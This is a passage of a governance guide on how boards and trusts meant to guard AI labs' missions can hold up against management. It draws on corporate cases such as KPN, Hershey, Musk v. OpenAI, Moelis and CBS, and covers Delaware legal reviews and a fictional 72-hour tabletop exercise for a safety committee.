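Dutch companies often protect themselves with an independent foundation that holds a call option. The option lets the foundation buy new preference shares, up to roughly the number of ordinary shares, whenever it decides the company is under threat. Each new share carries a vote. The foundation usually pays only a quarter of the face value, which may be a few cents a share, and can arrange a bank loan in advance.

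Suppose a company has 100 ordinary shares and a bidder owns 30 of them. The foundation uses its option and receives 99 preference shares, which brings the total to 199 votes. The foundation now has 49.7% of the votes, and the bidder's share falls from 30% to 15%. Even if the bidder bought every ordinary share, it would have only 50.3%. This device mainly reduces the voting power of every ordinary shareholder, whereas a poison pill takes value from the bidder.

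The protection is temporary. Dutch takeover law would normally require a foundation with this many votes to bid for the whole company, but it exempts the foundation for up to two years. Dutch courts also expect such a defence to be proportionate.

KPN, the former state telephone company, faced a takeover bid in 2013. América Móvil, the Mexican group controlled by Carlos Slim, already owned nearly 30% of KPN and announced on 9 August that it intended to bid for the rest. On 29 August KPN's foundation exercised its option and received almost half the votes. The foundation objected that América Móvil was acting without KPN's agreement, and that staff, customers and Dutch society had interests at stake. América Móvil dropped its bid in October, and in January 2014 KPN's shareholders agreed to cancel the foundation's shares.

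The drug maker Mylan, run from Pennsylvania but legally Dutch, had a similar foundation. Its Israeli competitor Teva offered about $40 billion for the company in April 2015. The foundation exercised its option on 23 July, for about €1.2 million, and four days later Teva withdrew and announced that it was buying Allergan's generic drugs business instead. Teva must have been negotiating that deal already, so the foundation was only part of the reason it withdrew. From the shareholders' point of view, the foundation may also have been wrong to treat the bid as a threat. Teva had offered $82 a share, and by the end of September Mylan's shares were trading at about half that.

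Both foundations passed all five steps, KPN's within ten weeks. But they had an easier job than a lab's guardian would. The bids were public, so nobody could hide the problem from the foundations. Management also supported them, and they didn't need engineers to do anything. The nearest equivalent at a lab is Anthropic's special share, which lets the trust elect directors without anyone having to change a computer system. The new directors would still need staff to carry out their orders.

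### When Hershey's trustees wanted to sell

In 2002, the threat to a school's mission seemed to come from the trustees who were supposed to protect it. The Hershey Trust Company managed the endowment of a school for disadvantaged children and controlled about 77% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey Foods. In July, news broke that the trustees wanted to sell Hershey Foods. They had a respectable reason, since more than half of the school's endowment was in a single stock.

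The people of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs, and the state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to court. On 4 September, about six weeks after news of the planned sale, a county judge barred the trustees from agreeing to a sale without the court's permission. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum company Wrigley, and abandoned the sale.

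The trustees' decision failed because it had no legal force, while Fisher's intervention quickly passed all five steps. Whether he should have intervened is less clear. The trust existed to educate children, but Fisher, who was running for governor, was mainly defending a town. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that stopping the sale had cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million lost by the trust.

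An outside enforcer can protect a mission from the board or trustees responsible for it, but the enforcer's own politics will influence how they act. OpenAI has two such enforcers, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and both are elected. Anthropic's trust has no obvious equivalent, because it is a purpose trust rather than a charity and relies on the company and its stockholders to enforce it.

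### Elon Musk and the right to enforce a charity's mission

Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, was neither a director nor an attorney general, so he needed another legal basis to sue. He argued that his $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman breached by building a huge for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations weren't specific enough to create a trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

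The court never settled that argument. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the claims (Fortune, 2026). The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form (The Decoder, 2026), and Musk's lawyer told the Daily Journal that there had been "no finding on breach of charitable trust". Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult and said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

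Musk's case shows that someone with almost unlimited money for lawyers can still lose by waiting too long to sue. It doesn't show that OpenAI kept to its mission, or that a donor can never enforce one. Guardians face the same risk because they tend to raise concerns privately first. A tester should find out when each possible enforcer's time limit starts and how long it lasts. If private talks are likely to drag on, the two sides can sign an agreement that pauses the time limit. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring many claims about charitable assets, so public enforcers have more time than Musk had.

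Attorneys general can also change their minds. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the two states to modify their 2025 agreement.

### What the defenders had to work with

| Case | Ready-made legal tool | Own money and counsel | Outside enforcer | Speed | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
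| craigslist | Partly: a judge cancelled two of three measures | Yes | None | Six months to act | Legal force |
| Ben & Jerry's | Partly: a veto over licensing, but no right to sue for the company | Weak: the owner controlled the budget | None | A year from resolution to announcement | Being carried out |
| KPN | Yes: an option on shares | Yes | Not needed | 20 days | Nowhere |
| Mylan | Yes: an option on shares | Yes | Not needed | Three months | Nowhere |
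| Hershey (the attorney general) | Yes: the power to ask a court to stop the trustees | Yes: the state's | He was the enforcer | Six weeks to an injunction | Nowhere |
| Musk v. OpenAI | Doubtful: a disputed claim to a charitable trust | Yes | The attorneys general had made their own agreement | 21 months from lawsuit to verdict | Legal force |

Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but legal tools seem to have mattered more than money. Musk and the craigslist directors could afford excellent lawyers and still lost. The Dutch foundations and Fisher each had a power that was already clear when the dispute began, and to use it they needed the losing side only to obey a court or accept the share register.

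Ben & Jerry's board announced its decision 17 months before the licence ran out, which gave Unilever plenty of time to find a way around it. If a guardian announced that a model's release would stop in six months, the lab's management could use that time in the same way. Giving notice may be fairer to customers, but a guardian should first ask what irreversible steps management could take in the meantime.

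### Whether investors should be able to remove a guardian

Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians both hurt investors and defeat their own mission. A mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended to tie anyone's pay to, and self-appointed guardians answer to no one, so nothing corrects them when they misjudge a situation.

As a remedy, they propose a "kill switch" like the investor vote that can end Anthropic's trust, though they concede it makes guardians more likely to give in. They also doubt that guardians at one or two labs would do society much good, because other labs would rush to take the profits that guarded labs gave up.

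The evidence that Ben & Jerry's board hurt investors is mixed. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Fried and Reiter mention that Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion, but the company also published disappointing results at the time. Gioino gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion, but over several months in which Unilever also made an unpopular attempt to buy a business from the drug maker GSK. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, which is a reason to check his account against others but not to dismiss it.

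The evidence that the board defeated its own mission is stronger, since Zinger went from holding a licence that could expire to owning the business. But a kill switch wouldn't have helped the mission, because the board's problem was that it gave an order it couldn't enforce. If Unilever had been able to fire the directors in 2021, it would presumably have done so, and the ice cream would have stayed on sale in the West Bank. The switch would have saved Unilever a lot of trouble, which is a good reason for investors to want one, but that is separate from whether it protects the mission.

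The two researchers count only three companies whose guardians can override investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude Hershey because they consider its trust's interests closely aligned with investors'. Three cases are very few to support a general claim, as they partly concede. Still, people who know the risks first-hand seem wary of the model. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both founded AI companies after leaving OpenAI, and that neither company has mission guardians.

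The strongest objection to the kill switch is that investors are most likely to agree to use it when a guardian blocks something enormously profitable, which is also when the guardian faces the most pressure and may be most needed. A high threshold such as 85% protects guardians well when investors disagree. But investors see the same lost profit whether the guardian is foolish or wise, so the switch could work as intended against a foolish guardian and still remove a wise one.

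The Dutch foundations' example suggests a compromise in which the guardian's orders expire but the guardian stays in place. A halt might lapse after 90 days unless the guardian renewed it with fresh evidence or an outside body agreed to extend it. Investors would know the most a mistake could cost them, and guardians could act without risking their positions. This wouldn't work if a danger took a year to fix and the guardian couldn't get an extension. Managers might also wait for the order to expire.

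Where a lab already has a kill switch, a tester can at least compare how long a halt order has to hold with how quickly investors could remove the people who gave it. Those people could complete a 30-day halt if calling a shareholder vote takes 40 days, but the halt might end early if a few large shareholders can remove them by written consent in a weekend.

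## Testing the legal documents before a dispute

A lawyer hired to look for weaknesses in Ben & Jerry's merger agreement when it was new might have found within a week that it gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf. A guardian can commission this kind of review while everyone is still on good terms. Waiting is risky because most fixes need the consent of the people they will restrain.

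The guardian first collects every document that could defeat its power and identifies the clause that supports each power. It then hires lawyers to find ways to challenge those clauses and rank the challenges by cost and speed. Finally, it argues the best challenges before a retired judge and fixes the text.

### Collecting the documents

The obvious documents to test are the charter, the bylaws, and the trust agreement or committee resolution. But any contract that moves votes, money or computing power can defeat an override, even if the override appears nowhere in its text. Rijo counted 33 exhibits to Anthropic's share offering. They show that Dario Amodei votes shares belonging to two charities, and that $42 billion of Broadcom notes cover Anthropic's chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which compounds instead of falling due in cash, so the debt would keep growing while a halt cut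 the lab's revenue. At that rate, a debt doubles in about eight years.

The lawyers should look for different traps in each type of contract:

- Voting agreements may oblige the guardian to elect particular people.
- Investors' rights agreements may give an investor a veto over the guardian's remedy.
- Loan agreements sometimes let the lender demand immediate repayment if new people take over most of the board without the old board's approval. Lawyers call this a proxy put, and a trust that replaced four of seven directors could set one off.
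- Cloud and chip contracts may fix delivery dates, charge for delay, or leave a copy of the model with a partner.
- Insurance and indemnity agreements may not cover a guardian whom management sues.

Lawyers have to read these documents together. Before Anthropic's listing, loops noticed that its certificate of incorporation used the term "Founders" but left the definition to an unpublished voting agreement. Earlier versions required approval from either 61% of the directors or one investor-elected director for certain matters, which were listed in another unpublished agreement. If the lab won't hand over a document, the guardian should record the refusal as a finding rather than accept a summary.

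Next, the lawyers expand the table of who can stop what. For each power, they add the exact words that grant it, any exceptions, and what happens if management ignores the order. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but that the company may refuse in order to protect confidential customer information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. An executive who wanted to hide an accident at a client bank would probably cite the exception for customer information first.

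The lawyers who attack the documents shouldn't come from the firm that drafted them, since that firm would be checking its own work. Their instructions can be short: they represent a chief executive who wants to release a model on Friday, and the guardian objects.

### The claim that the board gave its authority away

Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts a company's business under the direction of its board, except where the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. If a guardian's power exists only in a contract, management's lawyers can argue that the board signed away authority it had no right to give up.

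This argument succeeded for a while against Moelis & Company, an investment bank. When the bank went public in 2014, it signed an agreement that required the board to get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for a long list of decisions. A pension fund sued almost nine years later. In 2024 the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company disputes, held several provisions invalid on their face. Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* explains that the judge first had to decide whether the agreement was an internal governance arrangement or an external commercial contract, because Section 141(a) restricts only the former.

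Three months later legislators introduced a bill to reverse the effect of the ruling. The bill added Section 122(18) to the Delaware Code, which lets a company promise a current or prospective stockholder that it won't take certain actions, or will first get the consent of named "persons or bodies". That wording seems to fit a safety committee. But the promise is unenforceable if it conflicts with the company's certificate, or if Delaware law would forbid it even in the certificate. Lawyers can test a clause by asking whether it would break Delaware law if it were in the certificate. The other party must also be a current or prospective stockholder, so a guardian without shares may want to buy a share.

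The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling in January 2026, but only because the fund had sued too late. A court can reject a challenge for delay if the disputed act is voidable rather than void. The court called the provisions voidable because the bank could lawfully have put them in its charter, and it counted a three-year limit from the signing in 2014. It didn't decide whether the agreement had violated Section 141(a), and it didn't consider the new statute.

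Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) expects the decision to make facial challenges harder in practice. Counting three years from signing, a contract signed in late 2025 should be safe from most of these challenges by late 2028. A secret contract may be open to challenge for longer, because a court might not start the clock until stockholders could have known about it. Because *Moran* distinguishes having a power from using it, someone could still challenge a particular override years later.

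The safest repair is to put the power in the charter. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) points out that the bank's planners could have done this but didn't. A cross-reference in the charter may not be enough. In *Seavitt v. N-Able*, another 2024 case listed in Richards, Layton & Finger's *Recent Decisions of Delaware Courts* (2025), the judge held that a charter can't import the terms of a private agreement just by referring to it.

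### Suits over the balancing duty

If directors halt a profitable model, investors could also sue them for failing to balance stockholders' interests against the mission. Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a lab worth $500 billion, listing would lower the minimum holding from $10 billion to $2 million, so thousands of investors might qualify.

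Plaintiffs who sue the directors would probably lose. Directors satisfy their duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors who keep good minutes should therefore defeat most of these suits. But suing is cheap, and the plaintiffs might obtain embarrassing documents or frighten a nervous director.

The ownership rule also limits who can sue when directors neglect the mission. Anthropic's trust owns one share with no claim on profits, so it almost certainly couldn't bring a balancing suit alone. It would have to replace directors or find investors willing to sue.

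### Working around a special share

A special share can lose its power even if its terms stay the same. If a charter lets the holder elect four directors and the board grows from seven seats to eleven, those four are no longer a majority. Anthropic describes the trust's directors as a majority of the authorized board, which is safer than a fixed number if the charter guarantees that majority.

Vacancies are another weak point. Unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, Section 223 of the Delaware Code lets the remaining directors elected by a class of stock fill an empty seat of that class. If trustees leave a seat vacant, the directors they elected might fill it with someone the trustees wouldn't have chosen.

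A deadlock could be worse. Under Section 226, any stockholder may ask the court to appoint a custodian if a divided board threatens the business with irreparable injury and stockholders can't end the division. The custodian's job is normally to continue the business, which favours management when the board is divided over whether to stop.

### Removing the guardian just before it acts

Opponents can get around a guardian's powers if they can remove its members first. Written consents make this easier because, by default, Section 228 doesn't require advance notice of them.

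Independent directors at the broadcaster CBS tried to prevent something like this in May 2018. Shari Redstone controlled about 80% of the votes through a family company, National Amusements, which owned only about 10% of the equity. She wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, which she also controlled. The ruling in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al* (2018) sets out the timetable:

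- On Sunday 13 May, a committee of independent directors decided against the merger. Fearing that Redstone would replace them, they planned to ask the full board on Thursday for a dividend of voting shares, which would cut her votes to 17%. It would take effect only if the courts allowed it.
- On Monday they and CBS sued for a temporary restraining order to stop her from interfering before the meeting. About two hours later, the court scheduled a hearing for Wednesday at 2 p.m.
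- About an hour before that hearing, National Amusements revealed that it had rewritten the bylaws by written consent. A dividend now needed approval from 90% of the directors, at two meetings at least 20 business days apart. Redstone's side had three of the fourteen directors, enough to block it.
- On Thursday, before the board met, the judge, Andre Bouchard, refused the order.

To get such an order, plaintiffs must have a claim that isn't frivolous, face imminent harm that a court couldn't repair later, and stand to suffer more without the order than their opponents would with it. Bouchard found that the directors met only the first requirement. He reasoned that a court could still strike down the bylaw, reinstate wrongly removed directors or provide a remedy for an unfair merger. He also relied on a 2002 decision, *Adlerstein*, which recognised a controlling stockholder's right to move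 first to protect its control. The two sides had settled before *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part IV* (Kotler and McDonald, 2018) discussed the ruling, so no court decided whether the dividend was lawful.

If the foundation's board tried to replace the members of OpenAI's safety committee, the committee would be in the same position as the CBS committee. Anthropic's trust is in a position closer to Redstone's, because it can elect a majority of the board. But Anthropic's founders control the general vote, and might claim the same right to act first on anything that vote decides.

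A lab's guardian would have a better argument about irreparable harm than CBS had, because a judge can reinstate a director but can't recall a model whose weights are already on other people's computers. The guardian would still need evidence that the model is dangerous. Ben & Jerry's directors didn't have enough evidence of the harm they claimed.

One repair is a charter rule that a guardian's removal takes effect only after, say, 15 days, and doesn't cancel a vote already under way. The delay would also keep a bad guardian in place for that long, which seems an acceptable tradeoff.

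### Ranking the attacks and arguing them in a moot court

An attack's speed matters more here than its chance of winning at trial, which is how lawyers tend to rank attacks. An attack with a one-in-five chance of surviving a trial two months away will already have worked by then if it takes effect in a day and the release takes an afternoon. The ranking should show who can start each attack, what it costs, how soon it takes effect, and how soon the guardian could get a ruling.

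The two or three worst attacks then go to a moot court, a mock hearing before a retired judge, preferably from the Court of Chancery. On a realistic timetable, taken from the CBS case, the guardian's lawyers file on Monday, both sides argue on Wednesday afternoon, and the judge rules in writing on Thursday. An hour before the hearing, management's lawyers should produce a document that changes the rules, as Redstone's lawyers did.

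Some failures will show up before the arguments begin. Each member of the CBS committee had to verify the facts in the complaint, so the real trustees should have to check and sign a statement by Monday's deadline. They also need someone who will testify about the danger, perhaps an engineer who works for the other side. Courts normally require whoever wins a temporary order to post security against the opponent's losses. If a lab claims a halt costs $20 million a day, a ten-day order could require $200 million in security, and a trust with no money needs to know who would provide it.

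The judge should end by naming the facts that would have changed the ruling. A moot shows only how one experienced person reacted, and knowing who is paying may influence that person. Giving the same papers to a second judge is a cheap way to check the result.

### One attack, from clause to repair

Larkfield AI, a fictional private lab, has a trust with a special share. The share elects three of the seven directors and carries a veto over releasing any model that the safety team rates as dangerous. The founders hold 60% of the ordinary votes. The charter forbids the company to "amend this certificate" to the share's disadvantage without the trust's consent. The trust's lawyers come back with four attacks, with illustrative costs and times:

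| Attack | Who can start it | Cost | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge Larkfield into a new company without the special share | The founders and four directors | $300,000 | One day |
| License the model to a friendly company that the veto doesn't bind | The chief executive | $50,000 | One week |
| Sue to have the veto declared invalid | A stockholder | $2 million | A year |
| Sue over the balancing duty | Holders of 2% of the shares | $1 million | A year or more |

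The merger costs more than the licence but is faster. The founders set up an empty company with an ordinary charter. Larkfield's board approves the merger four to three, the founders sign a written consent, and their lawyers file a certificate with the state. The merger converts the trust's share into $100 in cash, and the new company releases the model that evening.

The trust's objection that it never agreed might fail, because Delaware courts treat a merger and a charter amendment as separate legal routes, even when they have the same effect. In 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court gave preferred stockholders of Avatex a vote on a merger that would have eliminated their rights, because their voting clause covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Preferred stockholders whose clause lacked such words had lost a similar case in 1989.

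At the moot, the trust's lawyers argue that the founders merged the company only to escape the veto, and cite Conrad Black's defeat in the Hollinger case. The judge is persuaded and would have stopped the merger, but the founders released the model on Monday, two days before the hearing.

The lawyers therefore make three changes:

- The consent clause now covers any change to the share "by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise".
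- No such deal can take effect until ten business days after the trust receives written notice.
- The company can't license or transfer a model covered by the veto to anyone who hasn't accepted the same veto.

Then they attack the new text. They find that notices go to a registered office where nobody opens the post, so they add the trustees' own addresses and require a reply.

The founders still have to vote for changes that restrain them. They are more likely to agree when they need something, such as money from a new investor or a regulator's approval. If they refuse to close a particular gap, the trustees at least know which attack to prepare for.

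### Getting an answer from a court early

A guardian that wants more than a prediction can sometimes ask for a declaratory judgment, which settles the parties' rights without ordering anyone to do anything. The dispute must be ripe, meaning real and developed enough to decide, because Delaware judges don't answer hypothetical questions. In *Moelis*, the Chancery judge found a facial challenge to the disputed terms ripe even though nobody had enforced them, according to LexPlug's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment because the suit was too late. It counted the delay from the signing, so it seems to have assumed that someone could have sued then.

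A court could therefore rule early on whether a power is valid, but probably not on whether halting a future model would be reasonable. The guardian also needs an opponent who disputes the power, because the court may have nothing to decide if the lab agrees that the power is valid. But if the lab does dispute it, the guardian might publicly lose both the case and the power.

A gentler option for trustees is to petition the Court of Chancery for instructions on what their trust agreement allows. The court's answer can bind the company and others who had notice and a chance to be heard. Judges are usually reluctant to exercise trustees' discretion for them, so "May we remove a director by written consent?" is a better question than "Should we?" OpenAI's foundation is a corporation, not a trust, so its committee would need another route.

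A Section 225 action settles who validly holds office as a director or officer. Any stockholder or director can bring one, and Anthropic's trust should qualify because it holds a share. These cases often take weeks or a few months, and in the meantime judges may limit the company to ordinary business. A moot should test whether a model release counts as ordinary business at a lab that releases models every few weeks. The action can't be brought before a dispute, because it requires an actual contested election or removal, and it wouldn't decide whether a halt was justified. The penalty for a company that disobeys is small, at no more than $5,000, though the court can also punish individual directors and officers for contempt.

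A formal legal opinion is the easiest answer to get, but it doesn't bind a court. A law firm that says a court "would" uphold a power is more confident than one that says it "should". The exclusions matter at least as much, because many opinions leave out fiduciary duties, and a challenge to a particular override would probably start there. Even so, with an opinion on file, a lab's top lawyer can quickly assure engineers that an order is lawful.

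### Whether the review helps the other side

A ranked list of ways to defeat a guardian would help anyone trying to do so. An opponent might find the same weaknesses without the list, since a listed company must publish its charter and many of its major contracts, and a determined chief executive can hire equally good lawyers. A guardian that avoids a review may therefore be the only party that doesn't know about a weak clause. But the list could still save an opponent weeks of work in a dispute that lasts days, so it is worth protecting.

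Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer secret if their purpose was legal advice. It doesn't cover the contracts themselves, and a client who shows the advice to outsiders may lose the protection. The privilege belongs to the client, so the guardian should hire the lawyers itself and keep the papers off the company's systems. If the company hires them, management may control the privilege. Any director could also ask to see the review under Section 220(d), which lets directors inspect company records for a purpose reasonably related to their position. To refuse, the company would have to prove that the director's purpose was improper.

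Attorney-client privilege may be weaker for trustees. In a 1976 Delaware case, a judge ordered trustees to show beneficiaries a legal memo that the trust had paid for. Delaware has since narrowed that rule by statute, and a purpose trust like Anthropic's has no beneficiaries. But Anthropic can enforce the trust, so its lawyers might argue that the company should have similar access. OpenAI's committee has a simpler problem, because some of the foundation directors who could ask for its review also sit on the company's board.

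Fixing a gap can also reveal it before it is closed, because a listed company has to explain a charter amendment to stockholders before they vote. A contract under Section 122(18) normally needs only the board's approval, so the company can close the gap with a contract first and amend the charter at the next annual meeting.

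## Running a tabletop exercise for a board or trust

A legal review can show that a safety committee has the right to halt a release, but not whether five part-time members would manage to do it over a weekend. A tabletop exercise gives some evidence about that, because the members must talk through an invented emergency while the facilitator gives them new information (an inject) at set moments. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Exercising Good Practice Guidance* supports a national programme to test "plans, structures and skills", of which a legal review covers at most the first two.

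The standard American method comes from the *HSEEP Manual* (2020), the guide to the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program run by FEMA, the federal disaster agency. NIST, the US standards institute, published a shorter manual in 2006, the *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, which mainly concerns computer failures. FEMA and NIST both assume that management and the players want the same thing, and NIST calls management's agreement to an exercise "an essential step". A committee whose job is to overrule management therefore has to change some of the method.

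### What AI exercises have tested so far

People who work on AI policy already play a lot of crisis games, but mostly about governments and races between companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between 2020 and 2024. Usually 8 to 12 people form teams representing two states and two technology companies that are competing to build extremely powerful AI. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort, and a facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. Think tanks, students and insurers have played, and four of the games were for AI companies.

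No team in those games delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew the risks well. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on a lab's good intentions, but the games didn't test a mission guardian, because the rules gave each team a way to win and no team played a board or trust whose job was to say no. The findings also rest on the recollections of three facilitators who had helped design the game and had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions.

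The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, runs another game. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a dozen players around a conference table, including a US president, a chief of staff and one person representing the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll decided its values. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, so a committee's 72-hour crisis would last about a minute in the game.

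Governments have mostly rehearsed cyberattacks. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held its first AI exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, with OpenAI and Nvidia also taking part (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). The four-hour exercise dealt with how companies and government would share information about an attack on an AI system (SecurityWeek, *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*). In a second exercise, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tried out a draft of the agency's playbook (CISA, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*). The research organisation RAND has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and academics (RAND, *"Day After" AGI Games*).

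The most useful lessons for a lab come from *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026). In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had no way to check the developer's account of how risky its model was. A lab's safety committee could easily have both problems.

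In October 2026, Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) relayed an Axios report that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were rehearsing for a backlash from the public and Washington after a disaster, most likely a cyberattack. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) compares these exercises to Pentagon war games. They concern how a company would deal with the outside world. OpenAI says in Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that it also has formal incident plans with escalation thresholds and on-call staff. But the groups it lists as coordinating the response (research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy) are all company teams.

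No public account describes a lab testing whether its guardian could overrule management, though a lab may have done so privately. The closest parallel comes from politics. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* describes five exercises in which 175 Republicans, Democrats and independents worked through the election of an authoritarian president to see whether democratic institutions would hold. Some players had served in the first Trump administration, so they knew from experience how an administration overcomes resistance. A lab's guardian could recruit former technology executives for the same reason.

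### Objectives, planners and scenario

FEMA recommends objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, city staff must send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it. A lab's version might be "Within 36 hours of a warning, the committee adopts an order that binds the company." An objective like "explore our governance" is no use, because any discussion would meet it.

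FEMA expects an organisation's senior leaders to set the direction of its exercises. At a lab, the guardian's chair should do this, because a chief executive could choose objectives that the committee is sure to meet. Management has to know the date and release some staff, but it doesn't need to see the scenario.

The people who plan an exercise normally don't play in it, and they keep its contents secret. Three planners may be enough for a committee: an outsider to lead, a lawyer who knows the guardian's powers, and an engineer who knows how the lab releases models in practice. The engineer's boss may ask what is coming, so before the engineer starts work, the chair should get management's written promise not to ask. NIST suggests starting to plan at least a month ahead, or three months for a complicated exercise.

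NIST also warns against long scenarios, because players pick the story apart instead of responding to it. One page is enough for the story. The accompanying technical evidence can be longer, but it has to be accurate, because one impossible detail gives a reluctant player an excuse to dismiss the whole exercise.

### Who should be in the room

The real trustees or committee members have to play at some point, because the main uncertainty is whether these particular people would act. A trial run with stand-ins, such as retired directors, is still useful. It will expose mistakes in the scenario before the exercise takes up the trustees' time, and it can also show whether the rules are workable. But the way stand-ins play is poor evidence of how the trustees would act. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players who felt confident in a role didn't necessarily portray it accurately.

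Deciding whether to invite management is harder. Real managers know how the lab works, and the exercise might show them that an order they had assumed was impossible is easy to carry out. But trustees may go easy on a chief executive they have to keep working with, and managers would learn exactly where the committee is weak. NIST's advice for senior and operational teams suggests exercising the two groups separately first and then together. In the first session, outsiders play management and are told to try to win. The real managers join the second session, after the committee has fixed its worst problems.

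The chair could announce the exercise in advance or run it as a surprise. A surprise shows who can be reached at short notice, but someone may mistake it for a real emergency. A reasonable compromise is to tell the players the date but not the scenario. Every message should still include the word "exercise", as FEMA recommends for exercise documents, because a forwarded email about a dangerous model could move the share price if the lab is publicly traded. The planners also need a way to stop the exercise if a real emergency starts.

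The guardian's own lawyer should take part, but by telephone. When a lawyer is in the room, members tend to wait for legal advice instead of deciding, and in a real crisis the lawyer might be unreachable. The facilitator can make the lawyer unavailable for the first few hours to see whether anyone else can find the clause that lets the committee act.

The facilitator should be an experienced outsider whom the guardian chooses and pays. At least two other people should watch and take notes. According to CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020), evaluators must keep an accurate written record, and a separate note-taker lets the facilitator concentrate on the discussion. Everyone should preferably meet in one room, because Intelligence Rising's facilitators found that people who played in person were often more engaged and less distracted by email.

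### Seventy-two hours at Fennick AI

Fennick AI is a fictional lab controlled by a nonprofit, whose safety committee can halt any release. The committee has five members. Three make a quorum, a majority of those present decides, and the chair must give 12 hours' notice of a meeting. Fennick plans to release a model called Heron at 9 a.m. on Monday.

Fennick's policy forbids releasing a model that breaks into a simulated hospital network in more than 5% of attempts with its safety filter on. The committee has read in a report that an earlier version of Heron succeeded in 2 of 100 attempts. At 9 a.m. on Friday, a test engineer writes to one of the members that the final version succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts last week, and that managers left that result out of the report.

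Management replies that the test was faulty because the filter was off for part of it. The engineer agrees, but has logs showing that it was off for only 10 attempts, which produced six of the nine successes. The other 30 attempts produced three successes, a rate of 10%. Three or more successes in 30 attempts would occur only about 2% of the time if Heron's true rate were 2%, and about 19% of the time if it were 5%. So the report probably understates the danger, but Heron could still be within the limit. A new test of 200 attempts would take five days.

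Before anyone plays, the planners write down the right answer, which is to hold Heron until the new test is finished. If they can't agree on that, the case is too close to score and they should change the numbers.

| Hour | Inject | Who gets it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Friday, 9 a.m.) | The engineer's message, among fifteen routine emails | One member | The member tells the chair |
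| 6 (Friday, 3 p.m.) | Management's risk report, which calls the test invalid | All members | They ask for the logs and question the engineer |
| 14 (Friday, 11 p.m.) | The chief executive threatens to resign if the committee orders a hold | The chair | The chair tells the others and finds out who could run the company |
| 26 (Saturday, 11 a.m.) | A letter from 600 of the 900 employees supports the release | All members | They reply, but don't treat the letter as evidence about hospitals |
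| 32 (Saturday, 5 p.m.) | Fennick's cloud supplier calls: its copy of Heron will go live automatically on Monday | The chair | The order covers the supplier, and someone with authority signs the cancellation |
| 49 (Sunday, 10 a.m.) | A reporter has the test figures and will publish at noon | The chair | The members agree on one statement and don't expose the engineer |
| 61 (Sunday, 10 p.m.) | A rival launches a similar model | All members | They ask whether this changes the danger or only the cost of waiting |

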